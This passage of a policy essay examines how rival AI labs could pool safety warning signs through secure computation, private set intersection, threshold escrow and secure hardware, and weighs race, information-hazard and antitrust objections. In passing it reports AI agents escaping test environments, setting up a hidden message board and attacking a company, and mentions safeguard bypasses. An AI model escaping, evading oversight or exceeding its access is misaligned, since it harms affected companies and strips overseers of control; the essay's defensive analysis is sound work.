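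The Boston pay study uses a simpler method. Each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals and sends the disguised totals to a server at Boston University. It sends the random numbers to a separate organisation, which adds them up. Subtracting the sum of the random numbers from the sum of the disguised totals leaves the true sum. Slides from a USENIX conference talk show that 69 employers took part in 2016 and 114 in 2017. The 2017 group covered 166,705 employees, or roughly 16% of the area's workforce. In 2025 Massachusetts chose the university to extend the system, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*. A new state law requires employers with 100 or more staff to submit pay data, so the statewide version does not depend on volunteers.

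Finance offers the nearest design for rivals who want to pool warnings of a disaster, which neither the farmers nor the employers were doing. After the crisis of 2007–2009, *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) argued that banks could have seen the danger sooner if they had added up their exposures, but that each bank regards its own as a trade secret.

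Their method needs no separate share-holders. Every bank privately gives every other bank a random number. It adds the random numbers it has received to its secret figure, subtracts those it has given out, and publishes the result. Each random number is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel in the total. In their example, three banks with secrets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 publish 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. These add up to 3.6, which modulo 3 is 0.6, the sum of the secrets. They also tried the method on public data covering 24 years of property loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, and recovered the exact totals. Six labs could use the same method with 30 random numbers.

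Banks could also measure how concentrated a risk is. After they compute the total, each bank squares its own share of it, and a second secure sum adds the squares. For the three labs' escapes, this gives (4/11)² + 0² + (7/11)², or about 0.54. An even spread would give 0.33, and 1 would mean every escape happened at one lab. The index could help labs distinguish an industry-wide fault from one company's bad test environment, though with so few labs it might also reveal too much.

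Abbe and colleagues admit that nobody can check whether the hidden inputs are true, but argue that privacy removes most of the reason to lie. They also expected banks to adopt the method quickly because it would cost so little, but banks do not appear to have done so. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) mentions a prototype that researchers had evaluated with banks on 2,500 records, and an Estonian system for comparing companies' financial reports that processed no more than a hundred records.

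### Private set intersection, for matching accounts

A lab can't tell from a total whether a user it banned last week has opened an account with a rival. To find out, the two labs can use private set intersection, a protocol that reveals the entries their lists have in common while keeping the other entries secret.

Swapping hashes of the entries can expose them. Even though a good hash function can't be reversed, Lab B can hash guesses and look for matches among Lab A's hashes. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and one modern graphics card can hash them all in under a minute, so Lab B could learn every phone number on Lab A's list. Email addresses are harder to guess exhaustively, but Lab B could start with leaked collections of real addresses. Mixing a secret key into the hash does not help if both labs know the key, because either of them can still test guesses.

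To fix this, each lab has its own key, and both labs blind every entry. The steps below use tiny numbers, modulo 23.

1. Both labs apply the same public hash to their lists. Lab A's two banned users become 2 and 9, and Lab B's become 2 and 6. They have one user in common, but neither lab knows this yet.
2. Lab A raises its numbers to the power of its secret key, 3, and sends Lab B the results, 8 and 16. Lab B uses its own key, 7, and sends 13 and 3.
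3. Each lab raises the numbers it has received to the power of its own key. Lab B turns 8 and 16 into 12 and 18. Lab A turns 13 and 3 into 12 and 4.
4. The labs compare the results. The number 12 is on both lists, so they share that user.

The order of the keys makes no difference because applying them in either order raises the original number to the power of 21. If Lab B returns Lab A's numbers in the order they arrived, Lab A can tell which of its users matched. Lab B can still hash a guess, but it cannot raise the result to the power of Lab A's key, so it has nothing to compare with the numbers Lab A sent. With a modulus of 23, Lab B could try every key. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or points on an elliptic curve, so there are far too many keys to try.

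This kind of matching finds only exact copies. If one lab records a phone number with its country code and the other records it without, the hashes won't match. It will also miss a banned user who returns with a new address and a new card. It works even less well for jailbreaks, because anyone can reword a prompt.

SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, has to handle both guessing and near-copies. Companies that make DNA want to check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Customers want their orders kept secret, and the list must also stay secret because it would help someone evade the check. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how SecureDNA protects both. The company's software disguises each piece of the order with a random number and sends it to a group of key servers. The servers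 apply a secret key, and the software then removes the random number. The entries on the list were transformed with the same key, so the database can find matches without its operators reading the order.

No single key server has the whole key. In the design Baum and colleagues illustrate, three of five servers must work together, and the servers limit how quickly anyone can submit pieces, which makes guessing impractical. To catch near-copies, the list includes predicted variants of some dangerous sequences. In a trial on 67 million base pairs (the letters of DNA) from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, more than 99% of sequences passed and none set off an alarm by coincidence. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run.

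In the same way, labs could keep a shared list of dangerous test questions and check whether any had leaked into a model's training data, without showing one another the questions. The check could still miss reworded questions, since there are far more ways to rephrase a sentence than any list could hold.

An independent review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), found weaknesses in the software around SecureDNA's cryptography but did not break the underlying mathematics. A step meant to let both sides verify each other's identity worked in only one direction, which weakened the limits on guessing. Version 1.1.0 fixed this. The developers told the reviewers that they also relied on monitoring for suspicious behaviour, which their published description had not mentioned. Labs that adopted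 such a system would need outsiders to inspect the whole system, not just the cryptography.

### Threshold escrow, for reports that no one wants to make first

Sometimes the holder of a warning sign would speak up if someone else did too. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, discuss this problem in sexual harassment cases, where the first person to complain takes most of the retaliation and may find that nobody believes her. They propose that victims deposit complaints with a trusted agent, who forwards them to the authorities only when a set number of complaints name the same person.

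The agent's silence also makes the complaints better evidence. Depositors do not know whether anyone else has deposited a complaint, so the second complaint cannot be a copy of the first unless the two people colluded. This would help avoid counting one piece of evidence twice. If two labs separately deposited reports about the same testing contractor, the reports would be close to independent evidence, provided the labs had not both heard the same rumour.

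Ayres and Unkovic's agent can read everything, so users have to trust it. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of the same name for American victims of sexual misconduct, which replaces most of that trust with cryptography. A victim identifies the perpetrator by something unambiguous, such as his email address. Her computer and a key server turn the address into a long, random-looking number without revealing the address to the people who run the server. Anyone who names the same man gets the same number, and each victim's computer uses it to derive the same secret line.

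Suppose the line is Y = 17X + 29, modulo 101. The key that unlocks the reports is 29, where the line crosses the vertical axis. The first victim's account gives her X = 5, so her computer deposits the point (5, 13) with her locked report. The second victim has X = 8 and deposits (8, 64).

One point reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is exactly one line through that point. Two points determine the line, so its slope is (64 − 13)/(8 − 5) = 17 and its intercept is 13 − 17 × 5 = −72, which is 29 modulo 101. A victim who reports the same man twice deposits the same point again, so she cannot unlock anything alone.

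Only a lawyer vetted by Callisto can read the points, and the lawyer then discusses the options with each victim. Callisto's staff have no key to the reports, so if a court orders them to hand one over, they can produce only encrypted data. The lawyer can rely on attorney–client privilege. This could matter a great deal to AI labs, because investigators could read copies of a report kept by rivals but not an encrypted deposit.

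A lab might use an escrow when it suspects that a contractor's test environment is leaking but does not want to admit that its own model has attacked a company. If a second lab named the same contractor, a lawyer could bring the two labs together. Callisto splits its key between two key servers with different administrators, because someone who stole the whole key could scramble every plausible name and look for matches in the database. This defence against guessing would have to be stronger here, because there are only a handful of testing contractors and a thief who obtained both halves could identify the subject of every report almost at once.

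Reports that never find a match remain locked. Ayres and Unkovic warn that an escrow can do harm if it attracts complaints that people would otherwise have made openly, and they would let depositors go ahead without a match at any time. Keeping unmatched reports locked is a serious drawback for AI. If no other lab had seen anything like OpenAI's improvised message board, a report about it would have stayed locked while the agents carried on. Escrow suits faults that several labs are likely to encounter but none would report alone.

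Other cryptographers have proposed different rules. *WhoToo*, the protocol in *Cryptography for #MeToo*, also keeps the identity of the accused confidential and makes false accusations traceable. Another design, SATE, lets each victim choose how many matches to wait for and divides the agent's work among a group of outside organisations. Rajan and colleagues object that people find it hard to trust a group in which no one is clearly accountable. Rival labs, however, would probably find it easier to accept several organisations than to agree on one.

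It is not clear how well Callisto has worked. TED reported that it was available to about 200,000 students in the 2018–19 academic year, with a goal of one million by 2021, but those figures don't show how many students filed reports or were matched. Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault* describes a service open to anyone with an American college email address and rates the evidence for it as "Emerging".

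### The cost of getting started

Estonia's experience best shows what a large project involves. Of the students who began a computing degree there between 2006 and 2012, 43% had quit by the end of 2012, and the technology industry wanted to know whether paid work was the cause. Finding out required linking tax records to education records, which secrecy laws made very difficult. Bogdanov and colleagues split both databases among three hosts: a government IT agency, the finance ministry's computer centre and Cybernetica, the company that had built the software.

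The hosts processed more than 10 million tax records and 600,000 education records. Preparing the data for analysis took 384 hours. A larger set of artificial data had taken 60 hours in the laboratory, where the servers were on one fast local network.

The team spent months explaining the method to lawyers and officials at several agencies, which took much longer than running it. The finance ministry's computer centre reviewed the source code, but it had no cryptographers and accepted the protocols because other researchers had examined them. After a lengthy review, the data protection authority decided that the project did not count as processing personal data and needed no permission. The participants relied on contracts that forbade the hosts to collude, as well as on the cryptography.

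People made ordinary mistakes, but these were unusually hard to spot because nobody could look at the data. When one of a student's two sources of income was blank, the software treated the whole income as missing, so most students seemed to earn nothing. Correcting this took about six days of computing. Then an analyst accidentally ran the old version of the script and lost eight more. In another step, someone mislabelled whether students had graduated or dropped out. The resulting graphs looked plausible, so nobody noticed the error until very late, after the hosts had shut the system down as agreed, and some graphs were unusable in the final report.

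Still, the secure study had an advantage over the usual method of anonymising the data. The statisticians ran a parallel study on anonymised data, which left out people with unusual combinations of characteristics and lost between 10% and 30% of the sample, depending on the group. Losing unusual cases would be especially harmful in a search for rare warning signs. The analysts later used the same software to study pupils with special educational needs, according to Cybernetica's *Sharemind powers pairing sensitive data in new CentAR study*.

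Labs would have trouble with definitions even sooner. One lab might count every restart of a test as a separate run, and another might record a break-in only if the model took data. If the labs add such figures in secret, they will get a precise total that means very little, and nobody will be able to check the entries to find out why. Lapets and colleagues say of their work in Boston that one company's mistake can distort the result irreversibly. They let companies correct and resubmit their figures while a session was open, and they spent a lot of time training the people who entered them.

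The Boston project took two years from its start to its first use. Himmelsbach and colleagues found that persuading and training people took more effort than anything else, and that maintaining the system has taken little. They also say full deployments remain relatively rare. Labs have more cryptographers than Boston's employers do, so they could probably write the software quickly. Agreeing on what to count and convincing six legal departments would take longer.

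### Secure hardware and private testing

A faster alternative is to give all the data to a computer that its own operators cannot look inside. Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave, that encrypts whatever it stores in memory. The processor can also sign a statement of which program is running, which is called attestation. Labs could together inspect a program for matching reports, check that the enclave was running it, and then send in their full reports. An ordinary program running in the enclave can compare reworded jailbreaks or spot that two accounts of an incident have the same cause, which would be very slow with secret shares.

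Bogetoft and colleagues argued against this even assuming nobody could break the hardware. One machine still holds everyone's data in readable form, and somebody has to install, update and back it up. Rajan and colleagues made a related criticism of an enclave-based rival to Callisto. As they understood the design, older reports would become unusable for matching whenever the developers changed the program.

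The assumption that nobody can break the hardware has since become much weaker. In October 2025 academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on enclaves in widely used server processors. In each, the attacker fits a small device between the processor and its memory. The device for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the one for TEE.fail less than $1,000. The TEE.fail team extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestations, so an attacker could make an unprotected machine look like a secure one. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, do not promise to stop attacks that need physical access.

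An enclave therefore offers little protection from whoever has the machine. If one lab hosted it, the others would have to trust that lab, which is what they were trying to avoid. Bogetoft and colleagues suggest instead that each party in a multi-party computation use such hardware to protect its own share. An attacker would then have to get into several organisations' buildings.

Most relevant research on AI models, including *SecureRouter*, has the slightly different aim of running a model under secure computation, so that the user does not see the model's weights and the server operators see neither the question nor the weights. An intelligence agency could then put classified questions about a pathogen to an unreleased model without revealing them to the lab. This would avoid some of the security clearances that Hersman's centre would need. But secure computation takes far more resources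 than ordinary computation, and frontier models are already expensive to run. There is no public evidence that labs have used any of these methods to pool warning signs.

### Which tools an advance in mathematics could break

Much of cryptography depends on problems that cryptographers believe are hard but have not proved to be. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in deployed algorithms they would not name. That gives users of cryptographic tools good reason to ask which ones depend on unproved assumptions.

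| Tool | Does it depend on an unproved belief? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | No | Share-holders who do not collude, and safe delivery of the shares |
| Double-blinded matching | Yes, usually about elliptic curves or similar problems | Each lab keeping its key secret |
| Callisto's escrow | Yes for scrambling names and locking reports, no for the secret line | Separate control of the two key servers, and honest lawyers |
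| Secure hardware | Yes, for the signed attestations | The manufacturer, and whoever has the machine |

No advance in mathematics will let anyone work out Lab A's count from the 37 it sent to the university alone. But the shares also have to be protected in transit. The Estonian hosts used RSA keys to protect their connections, and the Boston system uses RSA to hide the random numbers from the university. An eavesdropper who recorded all the shares in transit and later learned to break the encryption could add them up to get the inputs. Labs can avoid this by sending their random numbers on a disk by courier. They could also encrypt the connections with the new post-quantum standards, which the two companies said were unaffected.

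Double-blinded matching is harder to fix, because the exchange itself relies on the hard problem. If Lab B kept the numbers that Lab A sent and later learned how to recover keys, it could work out Lab A's key from a single user whom both labs had banned. It could then identify others on Lab A's list by testing guesses. The labs could avoid this by splitting both lists among three share-holders and comparing the entries there, but that is slower and requires trusting the holders not to collude.

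Labs might reasonably accept the risk and use the faster method for a list of banned accounts, which is out of date within months. The slower method would be better for a set of test questions about pathogens, because those could stay dangerous for decades.

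## The case against pooling

Cryptography can hide who sent a warning sign, but it can't control what the recipients do with it. Sceptics of pooling fear that news of a rival's progress would make labs hurry, that a collection of dangerous findings would attract thieves and imitators, and that leading firms meeting to discuss safety would come to protect one another from competition.

### News of a rival's progress

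The best-known model behind the first fear is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a set maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so caution lowers a team's chance of winning. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

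A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing a level just under 0.3. That would give it almost a 30% chance of success, which is better than losing. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.2, where the second team could win only by giving up all its safety and making disaster certain. In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Close rivals are therefore the most dangerous. With the same enmity, a gap of 0.05 would leave the leader with a 95% chance of disaster.

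A team that knows only its own capability behaves differently. If it is strong, it is probably ahead and can afford to be careful, but if it is weak, it gambles. A team that doesn't know even its own capability has less reason to gamble, because it can't tell whether it needs to. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
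|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Labs know roughly how capable their own models are, so pooling would move them from the fourth column towards the fifth. That raises the risk in both rows where µ is 2, where skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. It lowers the risk in the first row, where skill matters less and the teams are not bitter enemies. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know in races where sharing lowers the risk and to keep it private where sharing raises the risk, though they note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

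Some evidence outside the model supports the fear. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After Sputnik went up in October 1957, he changed course, and the United States launched a satellite within four months. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar reaction among people who had to choose between safe and unsafe development. A lab that learns from a pooled report that it is behind might react the same way.

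The best reply begins with luck. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let the team with the lower score win sometimes. They call the advantage of a higher score "decisiveness", m, and the chance that team 1 wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where the lead is team 1's score minus team 2's, and e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 60% of the time if m is 2 and 98% of the time if m is 20. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners buys little, so even close rivals take more care. In one set of simulations, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6, where the same lead wins 77% of the time.

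Public knowledge can also show that two rivals are far apart, so that neither needs to rush. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, partly because its leader, Khrushchev, boasted about them, so the United States quickly built its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that by 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. *Safety Not Guaranteed* likewise finds that a laggard with little capability holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up.

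It is unclear which case describes the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI found much the same attack on elliptic curves within weeks of each other, which suggests that they are close rivals, the dangerous case for pooling. But nobody has measured how decisive a small lead in AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to become more decisive as a field matures and progress becomes predictable, so pooling might be safer early in a race than near its end.

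Both models also leave out agreements to slow down, which became a real possibility in September 2026 when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can either race or move no faster than safety research. If either firm gets ahead of that research, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's newest work stays hidden for a while, so a firm that breaks an agreement to hold back can build a lead before its rival notices.

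Suppose safety research moves at 40% of a lab's top speed. A year at top speed raises a lab's own profits by 65% and cuts its rival's by 26%, and both labs discount future profits at 25% a year. Under these invented values, the formulas give three ranges:

- If the chance of disaster is below about 11% for each year spent ahead of safety research, no truce can last.
- If it is above about 26%, a truce can last however long the labs' work stays hidden.
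- In between, a truce can last only if each lab learns of the other's progress soon enough. At 13% a year, that means within about eight months.

Racing remains a stable outcome in all three ranges, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

Their result also suggests that a warning sign pushes labs towards restraint if it reveals only danger, but can push them either way if it reveals progress. In the example, labs that thought the risk was 10% a year would race, but a truce would become possible if pooled near misses persuaded them that it was 13%. This goes a step beyond the model, which assumes that firms already know the risk.

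Most warning signs contain some of each. A description of how a banned group disguises its accounts reveals almost nothing about how advanced a lab is, and a bypass reveals little more. How much a near miss reveals depends on the details. The escape by OpenAI's agents in July showed that they could find an unknown flaw, but a lab could report that a wrong setting had left a test connected to the internet and leave out what its model did next. A capability result is nearly always news of progress. The first argument is therefore strong against circulating test scores for unreleased models but weak against sharing most other warning signs.

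### A collection worth stealing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the race model, popularised the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper that classifies the ways true information can do harm. A general idea can be dangerous even without details, because people who know that something works also know where to spend their effort. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also do harm. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later recovered from an al-Qaeda computer, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

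Pooling warnings could speed the spread of dangerous abilities among the pool's own members. If a lab reports that its model has become dangerous in some new way, five competitors learn that the ability is within reach and roughly what to test for. Most of their staff will use that information to protect people. But a company that might have found the ability by chance in a year could now have it in three months, and so could anyone who steals its model.

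The other problem is theft, as happened to police files in BlueLeaks. Suppose six labs each hold one dangerous finding, and each has a 2% chance a year of a break-in that takes everything it holds. If the labs keep their findings to themselves, thieves take an average of 0.12 findings a year. If every lab sends its finding to all the others, any one break-in exposes all six. The chance of at least one break-in is 11%, so the average rises to 0.68, more than five times as high. If the labs instead deposit one extra copy of each finding in a hub that is as secure as they are, the average is about 0.24. On these numbers a hub is safer than mutual copying, but it would also attract more skilled thieves.

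The NSA's loss of hacking tools shows the harm a leak can do. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained some of the agency's methods for exploiting software flaws and published a batch in April 2017. In May, attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used one of these methods to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England.

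The best reply comes from the same episode. *The Washington Post* reported that the agency warned Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a fix in March, a month before the method became public, and computers that installed it were safe from that method. If the agency had told Microsoft years earlier, far fewer machines would have been vulnerable. Keeping a finding secret doesn't help if somebody else steals it or discovers it independently, and labs working on similar models will probably discover many of the same things.

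This reply works when someone can repair the weakness. A lab can block a bypass within days, and a software company can usually fix a flaw within months. But nobody can make every human immune to a new pathogen. This is a problem for Hersman's plan to start with biology, where pooling would fill the largest gap but a leak would do the most lasting harm.

Labs can reduce the risk by sharing less than the full finding. They could share a safeguard without the method it blocks, or compare scrambled lists, as SecureDNA does with dangerous sequences. They could also delete findings they no longer need. Even with these measures, a careful reader can still infer something. Cryptographers guessed a good deal from the NSA's advice in December, and six labs suddenly adopting the same safeguard would also be a hint.

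### What the law lets competitors discuss

The third argument is that pooling could help members limit competition. If a lab tells the others that its unreleased model has crossed a danger threshold and that it will delay the launch until March, they learn that they can delay too without losing customers. Users would then wait longer for better models and keep paying the same price, even though nobody had proposed a deal. Members could also warn one another about a way to bypass safeguards, leave smaller developers exposed to it, and then point to those developers' worse safety record.

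Rivals could even use the race model as an excuse to reduce competition. With µ at 2, enmity at 1 and all capabilities public, the chance of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but competition authorities exist to scrutinise such mergers.

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing, but judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. An exchange is more suspect if a few firms dominate the market, or if the information is recent, identifies individual firms, or concerns prices and plans. Discussions of unreleased products among a handful of labs would be suspect on several of these grounds.

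A safety motive doesn't excuse an agreement that suppresses competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, unsafe work. In a closer parallel to pooling, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers in 1969 of delaying the introduction of pollution-control technology through an agreement to share it. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge.

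Courts are much friendlier to technical standards. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, writes that courts nearly always approve reasonable processes for setting standards, but he expects a bare agreement to restrain AI innovation to fail in court. He also gives an example of how this leniency can go wrong. Makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep a plastic rival out of a fire-safety code, so they packed a 1980 meeting of the association that wrote the code with about 230 recruits, and the proposal to include plastic lost by four votes. The Supreme Court later allowed liability for packing the meeting, and plastic conduit is now common.

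European Union law bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and a single meeting can be enough if one firm reveals its plans and the others take them into account. Firms can defend an agreement that brings benefits if consumers get a fair share of them, the restrictions are indispensable and real competition survives. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that other parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a common design for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank. By the same reasoning, labs could probably agree on a common form for incident reports, but not on how much safety to offer.

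In April 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and differs from prices or business plans. The agencies do not appear to have withdrawn the statement. But in December 2024 they withdrew the broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors that set out their general approach, and did not replace them at the time. The statement also does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. It would apply fairly well to information about a bypass or a theft attempt, but poorly to a test result on an unreleased model. The 2015 Act gives firmer protection for sharing cyber threat information, for as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

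### The cartel objection in 2026

In July 2026 two senators, Banks and Schiff, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for labs that share threat information, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also tried to put an AI exemption into the annual defence bill. Amodei then made the far larger request that rivals be allowed to slow down together, and most of the objections that followed were to his request.

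Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because regulation keeps newcomers out and the exemption lets incumbents cooperate. He was giving a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, called the policy "cartel-like" (Information Age, 2026, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*), and the head of Cohere had made a similar criticism.

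Defenders of open models, which anyone can download and run, worry about who sets the thresholds. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier from his proposed standards body. But Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* cites an estimate that the main stage of training becomes three times as efficient every year. At that rate, training that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.2 million in four years, so a fixed threshold would soon apply to small teams. The incumbents who fund the body would have little reason to raise the threshold. The same objection applies to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and to any pool that regulators make a condition of doing business.

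In a September lawsuit, customers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Whatever its merits, a suit like this gives company lawyers another reason to keep staff out of shared meetings.

The best reply is that existing law lets labs warn one another about a danger, which is different from agreeing what to do about it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the harder case, coordinated slowing. Nearly all opposed a special exemption from Congress, but many wanted guidance from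 the agencies. One suggestion was a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a firm whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department used such a letter in 2000 to approve an electricity research institute's plan to exchange cyber threat information. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but even they propose a structure for safety talks.

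Good rules may not be enough to keep the firms honest. Mueller (2026) thinks careful design and government support can manage the risk that an industry captures its own standards. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue that capture by large AI firms is already an emergency, and they include contentious readings of antitrust law among the methods of capture. A pool could at least admit any developer that can keep a secret, warn non-members about bypasses that affect them, and have a competition lawyer at every meeting. These rules would be a small burden for members who only wanted to discuss threats, so refusing to adopt them would suggest that members had other aims.

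### What each argument rules out

| If this worry is right | Labs should not exchange | They could still exchange |
|---|---|---|
| News of progress speeds the race | Scores and expected completion dates for unreleased models | Banned groups' methods, bypasses, faults in test environments and evidence that a risk is greater than they thought |
| Findings leak or teach | Working methods, above all where nobody can repair the weakness | Safeguards, scrambled lists and flaws that the recipient can fix quickly |
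| Leading firms collude | Prices, launch plans and any joint decision to delay or to exclude a rival | Technical accounts of threats and faults, which smaller developers also receive |

The case against pooling is strongest for capability results, because each worry counts against passing them between rivals. But they are also among the most valuable warning signs. In August, an outside evaluator with access to both OpenAI's Astra and a rival's comparable model could have compared the two and told OpenAI how worried to be, without giving either lab the other's scores.

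## Whether rivals will contribute unless they are forced to

Even with a safe way to exchange warning signs, each lab has to decide whether to send any. The Frontier Model Forum relies on its members to share them voluntarily. Hersman would make sharing less risky by limiting its legal consequences, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have made some reports compulsory. These approaches reflect a disagreement about how strongly a lab is tempted to stay silent.

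### Why silence can pay

Suppose six labs belong to a pool, and each has one warning sign to report this year. Each report saves every other member $3 million by helping it avoid an incident. It costs the sender $4 million in staff time, legal risk and lost advantage. The table shows one lab's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

| Other labs that report | This lab reports | This lab stays silent |
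|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 15 |

The lab is $4 million better off if it stays silent, whatever the others do. But if all six labs reason this way, which economists call free-riding, each gets nothing instead of the $11 million it could have had.

Labs deal with one another year after year, so they can cut off a member that never contributes. A lab that reports every year gets 11 a year. If it values next year's money at 90% of this year's, that income is worth 110 today. A silent lab gets 15 a year until the others notice and exclude it. If they have a chance p of noticing each year, its income is worth 15/(0.1 + 0.9p) today. Reporting is therefore worth more than staying silent as long as p is above about 4%.

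If the report instead describes an embarrassing near miss and would cost the lab $12 million, honesty brings in only $3 million a year, and p has to be above 44%. That is hard to achieve, because a lab that sends nothing may have found nothing. The difference in cost may help explain why labs exchanged signals about model copying, which were cheap to share, but apparently not about their agents' escapes.

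### Two models of security sharing

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) studied the same temptation when ISACs were new. In their model, firms that share what they learn about security can each spend less on it, because one firm's spending also helps protect the other. Under some conditions they also end up safer, but each firm would rather receive information than give it.

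A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Two labs each want $12 million worth of protection, and when a lab shares its results, its rival gains protection worth half of what the lab spent. If both share, each needs to spend only $8 million, because the other's findings are worth $4 million to it. If Lab A stops sharing but Lab B continues, Lab B has to spend the full $12 million, while Lab A receives $6 million worth of findings and can cut its own spending to $6 million. By not sharing, Lab A saves $2 million and costs Lab B $4 million. If neither shares, both spend $12 million. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms need some incentive to share, or the benefits will not appear.

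Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) are more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. They model two firms that sell competing products to customers who buy more from a firm whose security they trust. When one firm shares more information or invests more in security, the other has a reason to do the same. Sharing is also worth more when the products are closer substitutes and competition is therefore fiercer. Larger firms benefit more from sharing than small ones.

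The models differ mainly in how they treat customers. Gordon and colleagues leave out competition for customers, so a firm gains nothing from making its rival safer. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, better security raises demand and lets firms charge more, which offsets some of the cost of sharing.

Labs resemble both. A frightening incident at one lab could put customers off AI generally or bring regulation that applies to every lab, so each has some interest in the others' safety. But a lab may also win customers when a rival has a scandal. Neither model includes a government that might order a firm to withdraw its product because of what the firm reported, which for a lab may be the worst consequence of reporting.

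### False alarms that slow a rival

If a pooled warning can delay a release, a lab that has fallen behind also has a reason to exaggerate. It could report that a technique its rival depends on produces dangerous behaviour, or describe an ambiguous test result as alarming.

Even occasional invented alarms make honest reports much less informative. In the earlier example, each lab's observation was five times as likely if the threat was real. Suppose a lab notices something odd 50% of the time when there is a threat and 10% of the time when there is not. If labs that notice nothing invent an alarm one time in five, alarms arrive 60% of the time when there is a threat and 28% when there is not. An alarm is then only about 2.1 times as likely if the threat is real, and three alarms raise the probability of a threat from 1% to 9%. With no invented alarms, they would raise it to 56%.

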